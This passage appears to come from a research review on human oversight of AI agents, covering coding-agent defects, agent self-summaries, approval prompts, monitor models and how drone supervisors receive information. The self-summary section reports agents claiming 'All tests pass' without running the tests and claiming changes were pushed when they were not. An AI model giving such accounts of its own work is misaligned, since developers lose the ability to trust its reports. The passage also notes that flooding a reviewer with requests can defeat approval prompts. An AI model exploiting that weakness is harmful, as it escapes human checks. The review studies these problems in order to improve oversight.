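*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that code is right if it passes its tests. Thirty-six people wearing eye-tracking glasses used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the supplied checks. In the last two, it had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and triggered a comment identifying the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

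People readily found the blatant defects because they couldn't go on to the next task until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers distinguish perceived oversight (how well people think they checked), behavioral oversight (their observable checking) and effective oversight (whether they fixed the defect). Most people checked. The table shows how far the 71 silent-defect tasks got along the main route to a fix.

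| Step reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two defects in different ways. The largest drop comes between the first two steps, where people reran the example they already had or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Telling people which requirement the tests had left out would probably have helped more than telling them to check more.

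Eye movements weren't a reliable sign of whether someone had fixed a silent defect or missed it. Across all participants, people who fixed a defect shifted their gaze less often than those who missed one. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other did not shift their gaze significantly more often in either task. Heart rate and breathing weren't useful signs either. Time was a better indicator. People spent 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix.

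The same 16 people rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect. Their sense of how carefully they had worked was therefore more informative than their confidence in the result.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it needs replication, but it fits the research on complacency. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, a much higher rate than developers would normally expect, so the participants may have been more suspicious than people at work.

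### Summaries that agents write about themselves

A developer who returns after a run usually starts with the agent's final message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with logs of what the agents had done. Of 5,851 recorded sessions in which real developers worked with coding agents, 5,115 had both a summary and a log that could be matched. On average, a summary referred to 9.4 percent of the agent's actions.

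This number makes the summaries look worse than they are. The median session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. The method matched each claim to at most one action, so four claims could cover at most 7 percent of 59 actions, even if one of them was "updated all twelve test files". Developers also don't need to hear about every file an agent opened. The figure shows that a summary is a poor substitute for the log, but it doesn't show that agents conceal ten out of eleven things that matter.

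The study doesn't reliably show how often the claims are false, because one of its validation checks failed. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't settle. The researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand and agreed with the model only 56 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model accepted 67 percent of the claims, while the human coder accepted 36 percent. By the automated count, 35 percent of all claims lacked support, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from that figure. The study passed a separate check of how well a model extracted plans from the agents' messages.

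The model also produced some of the matches used to calculate the one-in-eleven figure. The researchers argue that its leniency could only have made the summaries look more complete than they were.

Some of the hand-checked claims would mislead a developer who relies on test results. In one summary, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched through the test files and had never run them. In another, the agent reported that it had sent its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no command to do so.

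The sessions also show that a plan is a poor record of what an agent did. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents dropped 28 percent of the planned steps on average. Straying from the plan isn't a reliable sign of trouble either, because developers were no more likely to later change or remove the code of agents that strayed further. An agent may drop a step because it has found a better way.

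When an agent had departed further from its plan, its summary resembled the plan more closely relative to the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich interpret this as the agent recasting its work to fit the plan, but some of the pattern follows from their formula. If the log contains every planned step in order, any sequence of steps that the summary shares with the plan is also in the log, so the summary can't resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. The finding still gives developers a reason to open the log when a summary matches the plan suspiciously well.

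### Approval prompts

An approval prompt is the only item in the table that makes the agent wait. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) describes how 35 developers of agent products reduce risk. Seven of them required users to confirm, approve or revise the agent's actions. One of their agents asked before running a command to delete a policy. Microsoft lets customers choose a person to receive a computer-use agent's requests for confirmation or more information. That person may not have seen any of the work that led to the request.

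People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call approval fatigue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the reviewer's attention as a limited resource and concludes that too many requests can make an agent less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

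In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, an agent that asked about every action would show a developer 59 prompts in the median session. Approving them at ten seconds each would take about ten minutes. But only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions, or 0.3 percent, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. An agent that asked only about those would prompt a developer about once every five sessions on average.

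Such rare prompts would deserve attention, but they would miss many faults. The pattern covers a few kinds of command and wouldn't flag an email to the wrong customer. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions, including payments, changes to permissions and messages to outsiders. Even those checks wouldn't have stopped the agent from estimating the aquarium's youth price, because estimating isn't a dangerous kind of action.

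In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites. The study compared four strategies that differed in how the person delegated the task and how closely they stayed involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve people's success at intervening as much once a problematic action became visible. Plans seem to help mainly by preventing faults, and only a little by preparing people for the faults that still occur.

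Whether people intervened also depended on whether they could tell that a risky moment called for their judgment. Someone who sees what looks like an ordinary click has little reason to press a pause button.

Taking part in the work may help with this. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* reports a study in which 16 people used both a standard spreadsheet agent and one called Pista, which let them intervene at every step. The researchers say that with Pista, participants detected errors that a review at the end would have missed. But taking part in every step uses up much of the time that delegating the task was supposed to save.

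### Long runs and several agents

The developers in the 2025 interviews could skip live monitoring partly because their tasks were short. Agents now often complete work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Park and colleagues analyzed online discussions from mid-2026 in which some developers reported that a good plan let agents run for days without interruption.

A longer run can lengthen the intervention window. In an invented example, an agent starts a two-hour job, mistakes a company's live customer database for a test copy at minute 5, and deletes the old records at minute 65. If stopping the agent takes one minute, the window lasts 65 − 5 − 1 = 59 minutes. If the agent made the mistake one minute into a ten-minute job and deleted the records at minute 6, the window would last only four minutes.

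The developer is less likely to be watching during the longer job, though. The final summary arrives at minute 120, 55 minutes after the deletion. An approval prompt at minute 65 would delay the deletion until the developer answered, but it would help only if the prompt named the database and the developer read it. If the agent worked on a copy of the data instead, the harm would occur only when someone applied the changes to the original, so both the summary and the log would arrive in time.

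Running several agents at once makes even a long window for intervening harder to use. Suppose a developer needs one minute to read what an agent does in ten minutes. Ten agents would take up all of the developer's time, and with 20 the developer could read at most half of the traces. If the developer chose that half at random, they would miss the line about the wrong database half the time, and they might not notice the mistake even if they read the line.

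Prompts add up in the same way. If ten agents each ask for approval every five minutes, the developer receives two requests a minute, each about a different project. The agents do nothing while they wait for an answer, so the developer has a reason to answer quickly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that existing examples don't establish how often a person should be involved, especially when supervising many agents at once.

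Another program could read the traces and select what the developer needs to see. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as monitors that pick out decisions a user should verify. For one set of trials, the researchers changed how programs behaved without making the programs' existing tests fail. One such change would be to accept answers that are similar in meaning to the expected answer, instead of only identical ones. The monitors generally found more of the important decisions, and more of the evidence for them, when the researchers first organized the material into a graph of related actions. Such a monitor could push a few messages to the developer in place of hours of traces. The main experiments scored only what the models found, so they don't show whether a developer with ten agents would act on those messages in time.

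## Dividing information among displays, messages, requests and briefings

A developer with ten software agents can read the plan before the run, keep a status line on the screen, get a message about a risky step, and open the log when needed. A design that combines these routes needs a rule for deciding which information goes where.

### Miller's case for briefings and reviews

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, notes that people delegate work to automation to free their attention for something else. If they follow an agent's reasoning as it works, they have to take in many of the facts and weigh many of the trade-offs they would have handled themselves, which uses up much of the attention they had saved. But they still need to understand the agent to tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Miller proposes moving some of this learning to times when people have attention to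 spare. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research needs for military AI, lists the occasions: training, planning and briefings before a mission, and debriefings and reviews after it.

Suppose a pilot has 40 drone routes to plan in a shift, and planning them by hand takes a minute each, or 40 minutes in total. If an agent plans the routes and the pilot spends 50 seconds checking its reasons for each one and 5 seconds approving it, the work still takes about 37 minutes. Now suppose a ten-minute briefing on how the agent weighs wind against battery power, held before the shift when no drones are in the air, cuts the checking to 10 seconds a route. The pilot then spends only 10 minutes on routes during the shift.

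Miller's premise is stronger when applied to time than to workload ratings. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found little sign that displays of reasoning added to workload when people supervised agents or judged their proposals. But a person who can comfortably read such a display for one agent may be unable to keep up with displays for 20.

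### A fault that no briefing mentions

A briefing can cover only what somebody knows beforehand. If a construction company puts up a crane overnight and the drones' map doesn't include it, the morning briefing won't either. A review after a drone hits the crane will reveal the problem, but only in time to help later drones.

Briefings can still help with unforeseen faults if they explain how the agent normally behaves instead of listing what might go wrong. A pilot who knows that the drones keep at least 30 meters from buildings can recognize a fault that brings one closer, whatever the cause. But the pilot also needs to see the distance during the flight. The officers of the Royal Majesty knew what "DR" and "SOL" meant, but this didn't help them because they never noticed the labels.

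Good messages can make up for a poor briefing, at least for problems that the software can detect. In Das and colleagues' drone experiment, a fuller briefing helped people who had the basic assistant but made almost no difference to those who had the planner. That benefit might be smaller in practice, because participants read each briefing just before a short scene, while a pilot on a long shift would have more time to forget it.

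These limits restrict Miller's argument to information that stays the same during the job. They don't refute it, because Miller proposes moving only some of the reasoning out of the task.

### Endsley's displays and explanations

The National Academies review, written by a committee that Mica Endsley chaired, divides information into display transparency, which gives people a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability, which gives them the logic behind an action, usually afterward. The committee thinks that people in fast-moving work will base their decisions mainly on the display, and that explanations will mainly improve their mental model of how the system behaves, which will help them in later situations. When people have time to study an explanation, such as before they approve a plan, it can also affect the immediate decision.

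The committee wants people to have access to the system's goals, plans, confidence and limits, and to its reasons where these affect a decision, so its scheme doesn't quite match the division between state and reasoning. Under this scheme, RoboLeader's "Dense Fog" could go on the display, while an explanation of how the software ranks fog against distance would come later.

Endsley and Miller therefore agree that agents shouldn't give long explanations during busy periods, but they disagree about how much to leave on the screen. Endsley argues that agents that learn will stop behaving as they did when people trained with them, so people will depend more on live displays. Her *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) also discusses how hard it is to keep up with such systems. Miller doubts that people on a demanding mission will have the attention to read those displays. The National Academies review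 leaves the question to future research.

Both could be right about different jobs. If a company updates its drones once a month, it can brief pilots on the changes before the next shift. If an agent changes its strategy during a flight, a briefing will be out of date before the flight ends, but a pilot with one drone can watch a display instead. A pilot with 20 such drones can't rely on either the briefing or the display, and dividing the information differently won't solve that. The company would have to give the pilot fewer drones or stop the agents from changing strategy in flight.

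### A robot that explains once

A designer can also decide what to leave out by what the person has already heard and how much time remains. Verhagen and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, tested such a rule with 72 people, who each worked with a simulated robot to rescue eight victims in a set order within ten minutes. The researchers divided them among four versions of the robot:

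- Silent: it wrote only when it needed help.
- Transparent: it reported what it was doing, what it had found and what it suggested.
- Explainable: it reported the same things and gave its reasons.
- Adaptive: it gave most reasons only once, then left them out of later messages of the same kind. With less than five minutes left, it sent only the most important messages.

Each person did the task twice. In one run, the person and the robot had four victims each and could work separately. In the other, they shared all eight, and the robot couldn't carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls. The researchers paused each run twice to ask eight questions about the robot. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

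| Robot | Working separately | Sharing the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

When people worked separately, all three communicating robots led to significantly better scores than the silent one. When they shared the victims, only the explainable robot did. The adaptive robot's score was only two points lower, so this doesn't show that repeating the reasons worked better than giving them once. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the researchers asked different questions in each run.

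People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one. Communication style had no significant effect on workload or team performance. People were more willing to leave victims they had found for the adaptive robot to collect than for the transparent or silent ones. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that hearing why the robot was heading for an area may have stopped people from doing the same job themselves.

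By the published timings, both pauses to measure awareness came within the first five minutes, before the robot applied the more drastic half of the adaptive rule and cut back to its most important messages. The scores therefore support giving a reason once, but they don't show what people knew about the robot after it stopped reporting most things. The robot also never made a mistake that someone had to catch.

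Giving a reason only once is risky if the reason can change. A robot might explain that it is skipping one room because someone has searched it, then skip a later room because its camera has failed. A person who sees only "skipping room 204" will probably assume the old reason still applies. It would be safer for the robot to leave out a reason only when it is the same as the last one it gave for that action.

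### Help that grows with the crew's workload

*Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application* (Roth, Schulte and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that assists a helicopter crew who also direct several drones from the cockpit. The agent adjusts how much it helps according to workload rather than time. The researchers added information about what it was doing so that the crew could follow these changes. They did not vary the amount of explanation with workload, although the title could suggest that they did.

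Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe how a version of the agent decides. It infers what the crew is doing from button presses, eye movements and speech. A stored model gives the demand that each task makes on eight mental resources, such as spatial vision or speech, and the agent combines these to estimate the crew's workload now and later in the mission. When it finds a neglected task, a coming peak in workload or a critical event, it chooses its response like this:

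| Crew's situation | Agent's response | What the crew receives |
|---|---|---|
| Not working on the problem but able to handle it | Directs attention to it | A dialog box, with the relevant objects highlighted |
| Overloaded, or would be if they took it on | Makes the job simpler | A button that carries out a proposed solution, or more automation |
| Unable to handle it, and the risk is high | Takes over the task | A spoken announcement and an entry in a list of adopted tasks |

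The crew thus has the least opportunity to examine a decision when the agent takes the most control. The list partly makes up for this because the crew can read it once the pressure has eased, like a short mid-mission review.

Roth and colleagues found that the added information improved situation awareness and performance. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* (2018), Brand, Ebersoldt and colleagues also found better awareness, and the people who worked with the agent thought it seemed more intelligent and humanlike.

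A designer could also cut explanations whenever a pilot's workload rises, except those about the problem the pilot is working on. The exception is needed because a fault often raises workload itself. If an agent's mistake sends three drones off course and the pilot starts working frantically, a rule based on workload alone would remove the agent's reasons just when the pilot needs them.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) recommends hiding the automation's reasoning by default and showing it selectively or on demand. In the study, 24 US Army aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks, and automation could take over a task when a model predicted too high a workload. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the predicted workload and the thresholds the automation used.

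They conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced both comprehension and projection, but their averages support only the drop in comprehension. Comprehension was lower with the panel (0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.78), but projection was much higher (0.63, compared with 0.29), and the NASA-TLX workload scores were nearly identical (61.0 and 61.4 out of 100). The experiment is therefore a poor basis for hiding the agent's reasons.

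The results show a clearer effect of who switches the automation on. Comprehension averaged about 0.84 when the pilots decided whether to accept each suggested change and 0.64 when the automation made the change itself. The comprehension questions included which tasks had been automated, which people remember more easily if they approved the change themselves. Making a decision can therefore inform supervisors as well as give them control, though each decision takes time.

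### An overview with details underneath

Layered displays combine push and pull on one screen. A short overview is always visible, and the supervisor opens the details by clicking or hovering. Magentic-UI does this when a user collapses a group of actions into a summary. The designer's rule is that the overview should contain whatever the supervisor needs to decide where to look, with the rest in the details.

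Showing an overview with details that can be opened separately saves reading time, but the supervisor will usually open the details only if something in the overview looks wrong. Suppose an overview shows a green battery symbol for every drone with more than 20 percent of its charge left. A drone flying into a headwind has 45 percent left and needs 50 percent to get home. The details list both numbers, but the symbol is green, so the supervisor has no reason to open them.

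The share of faults that a layered display reveals is

*v* × *a* + (1 − *v*) × *b*

where *v* is the share of faults that change the overview, *a* is the chance that the supervisor opens the details after a change, and *b* is the chance that they open them anyway. The formula assumes that the details always reveal the fault. If *v* is 0.6, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.05, the supervisor finds 56 percent of faults. Training that persuaded supervisors to open the details after every change would raise this to 62 percent. An overview that reflected 80 percent of faults would raise it to 73 percent, even if the supervisors behaved as before.

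The designer could improve the battery symbol by making it show the margin, which is the charge left minus the charge needed. The new symbol takes up no more space, and it turns red for the drone in the headwind. Ecological displays use the same principle, revealing faults through comparisons that separate readings hide. Combining several readings into a single "health" score can hide a fault, because four good readings can offset a bad one. If the overview has room for only one symbol, it should show the worst reading instead of the average.

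To catch faults that don't affect the overview, the software could occasionally open the details of a randomly chosen drone. If this raised *b* from 0.05 to 0.25, the pilot in the first calculation would find 64 percent of faults instead of 56. But the pilot would have to read details that usually show no fault, and might start closing them unread.

### Allocating the information for one job

In this invented example, a pilot supervises 20 delivery drones and needs 10 seconds to decide and act after reading. All the times are assumed.

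| Information | Time left to act | Would the pilot notice the problem without it? | Reading time | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and planned route | Varies | No | Under 1 s | Continuous display |
| Battery margin | Minutes | No | 1 s | Continuous display, plus a message if it gets low |
| Engine fault and landing spot | 20 s | Perhaps, but late | 3 s | Message |
| Destination that doesn't match the order | 4 min | No | 3 s | Message |
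| Reason for a detour | 3 min | Yes, on the map | 6 s | Request |
| How the software weighs wind against battery | Not urgent | No | 10 min | Briefing |
| Changes in the latest update | Not urgent | No | 5 min | Briefing |
| Full log of an aborted flight | Flight is over | Yes | 30 min | Review |

The engine fault needs a message because of its 20-second deadline. Reading, deciding and acting take 13 seconds, which leaves 7 for the pilot to turn to the message and choose a landing spot away from people. If the pilot had to ask, forming the question and waiting for the answer would take another 5 seconds, leaving only 2. The message should include the cause if this adds only a word or two.

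The pilot has much longer to deal with a wrong destination, but relying on the pilot to request the information would still be a mistake, because the drone flies normally and gives the pilot no reason to ask. The drone can't send the message itself if its own software treats the address as correct. Separate software has to compare the drone's destination with the customer's order and alert the pilot before the drone releases the package.

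The battery margin changes throughout the flight, so it belongs on the display. It should be quick to read, because each second spent reading it per drone adds 20 seconds to a full round. A colored bar that takes one second to read is acceptable, but a sentence that takes three seconds would add a minute.

The explanation for a detour can wait until the pilot asks, because the pilot can see the detour and has time to ask. With 20 drones on the map, though, the pilot could easily miss one leaving its route, so the display should mark it. If the detour takes the drone toward an airport and the pilot has only 15 seconds left to intervene, the pilot should stop the drone before asking why.

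The explanation of wind and battery power takes far too long to read in flight, but it stays the same all day, so the pilot can learn it in a briefing beforehand. The list of changes belongs in the same briefing, since an update can make last month's explanation wrong.

None of these rows covers the new crane. The pilot might spot it in time if the display included the date of the drone's map, but a designer would first have to realize that the date mattered. If the review of an aborted flight shows that an old map was the cause, the designer can add the date to the display and the company can mention the crane in the next briefing.
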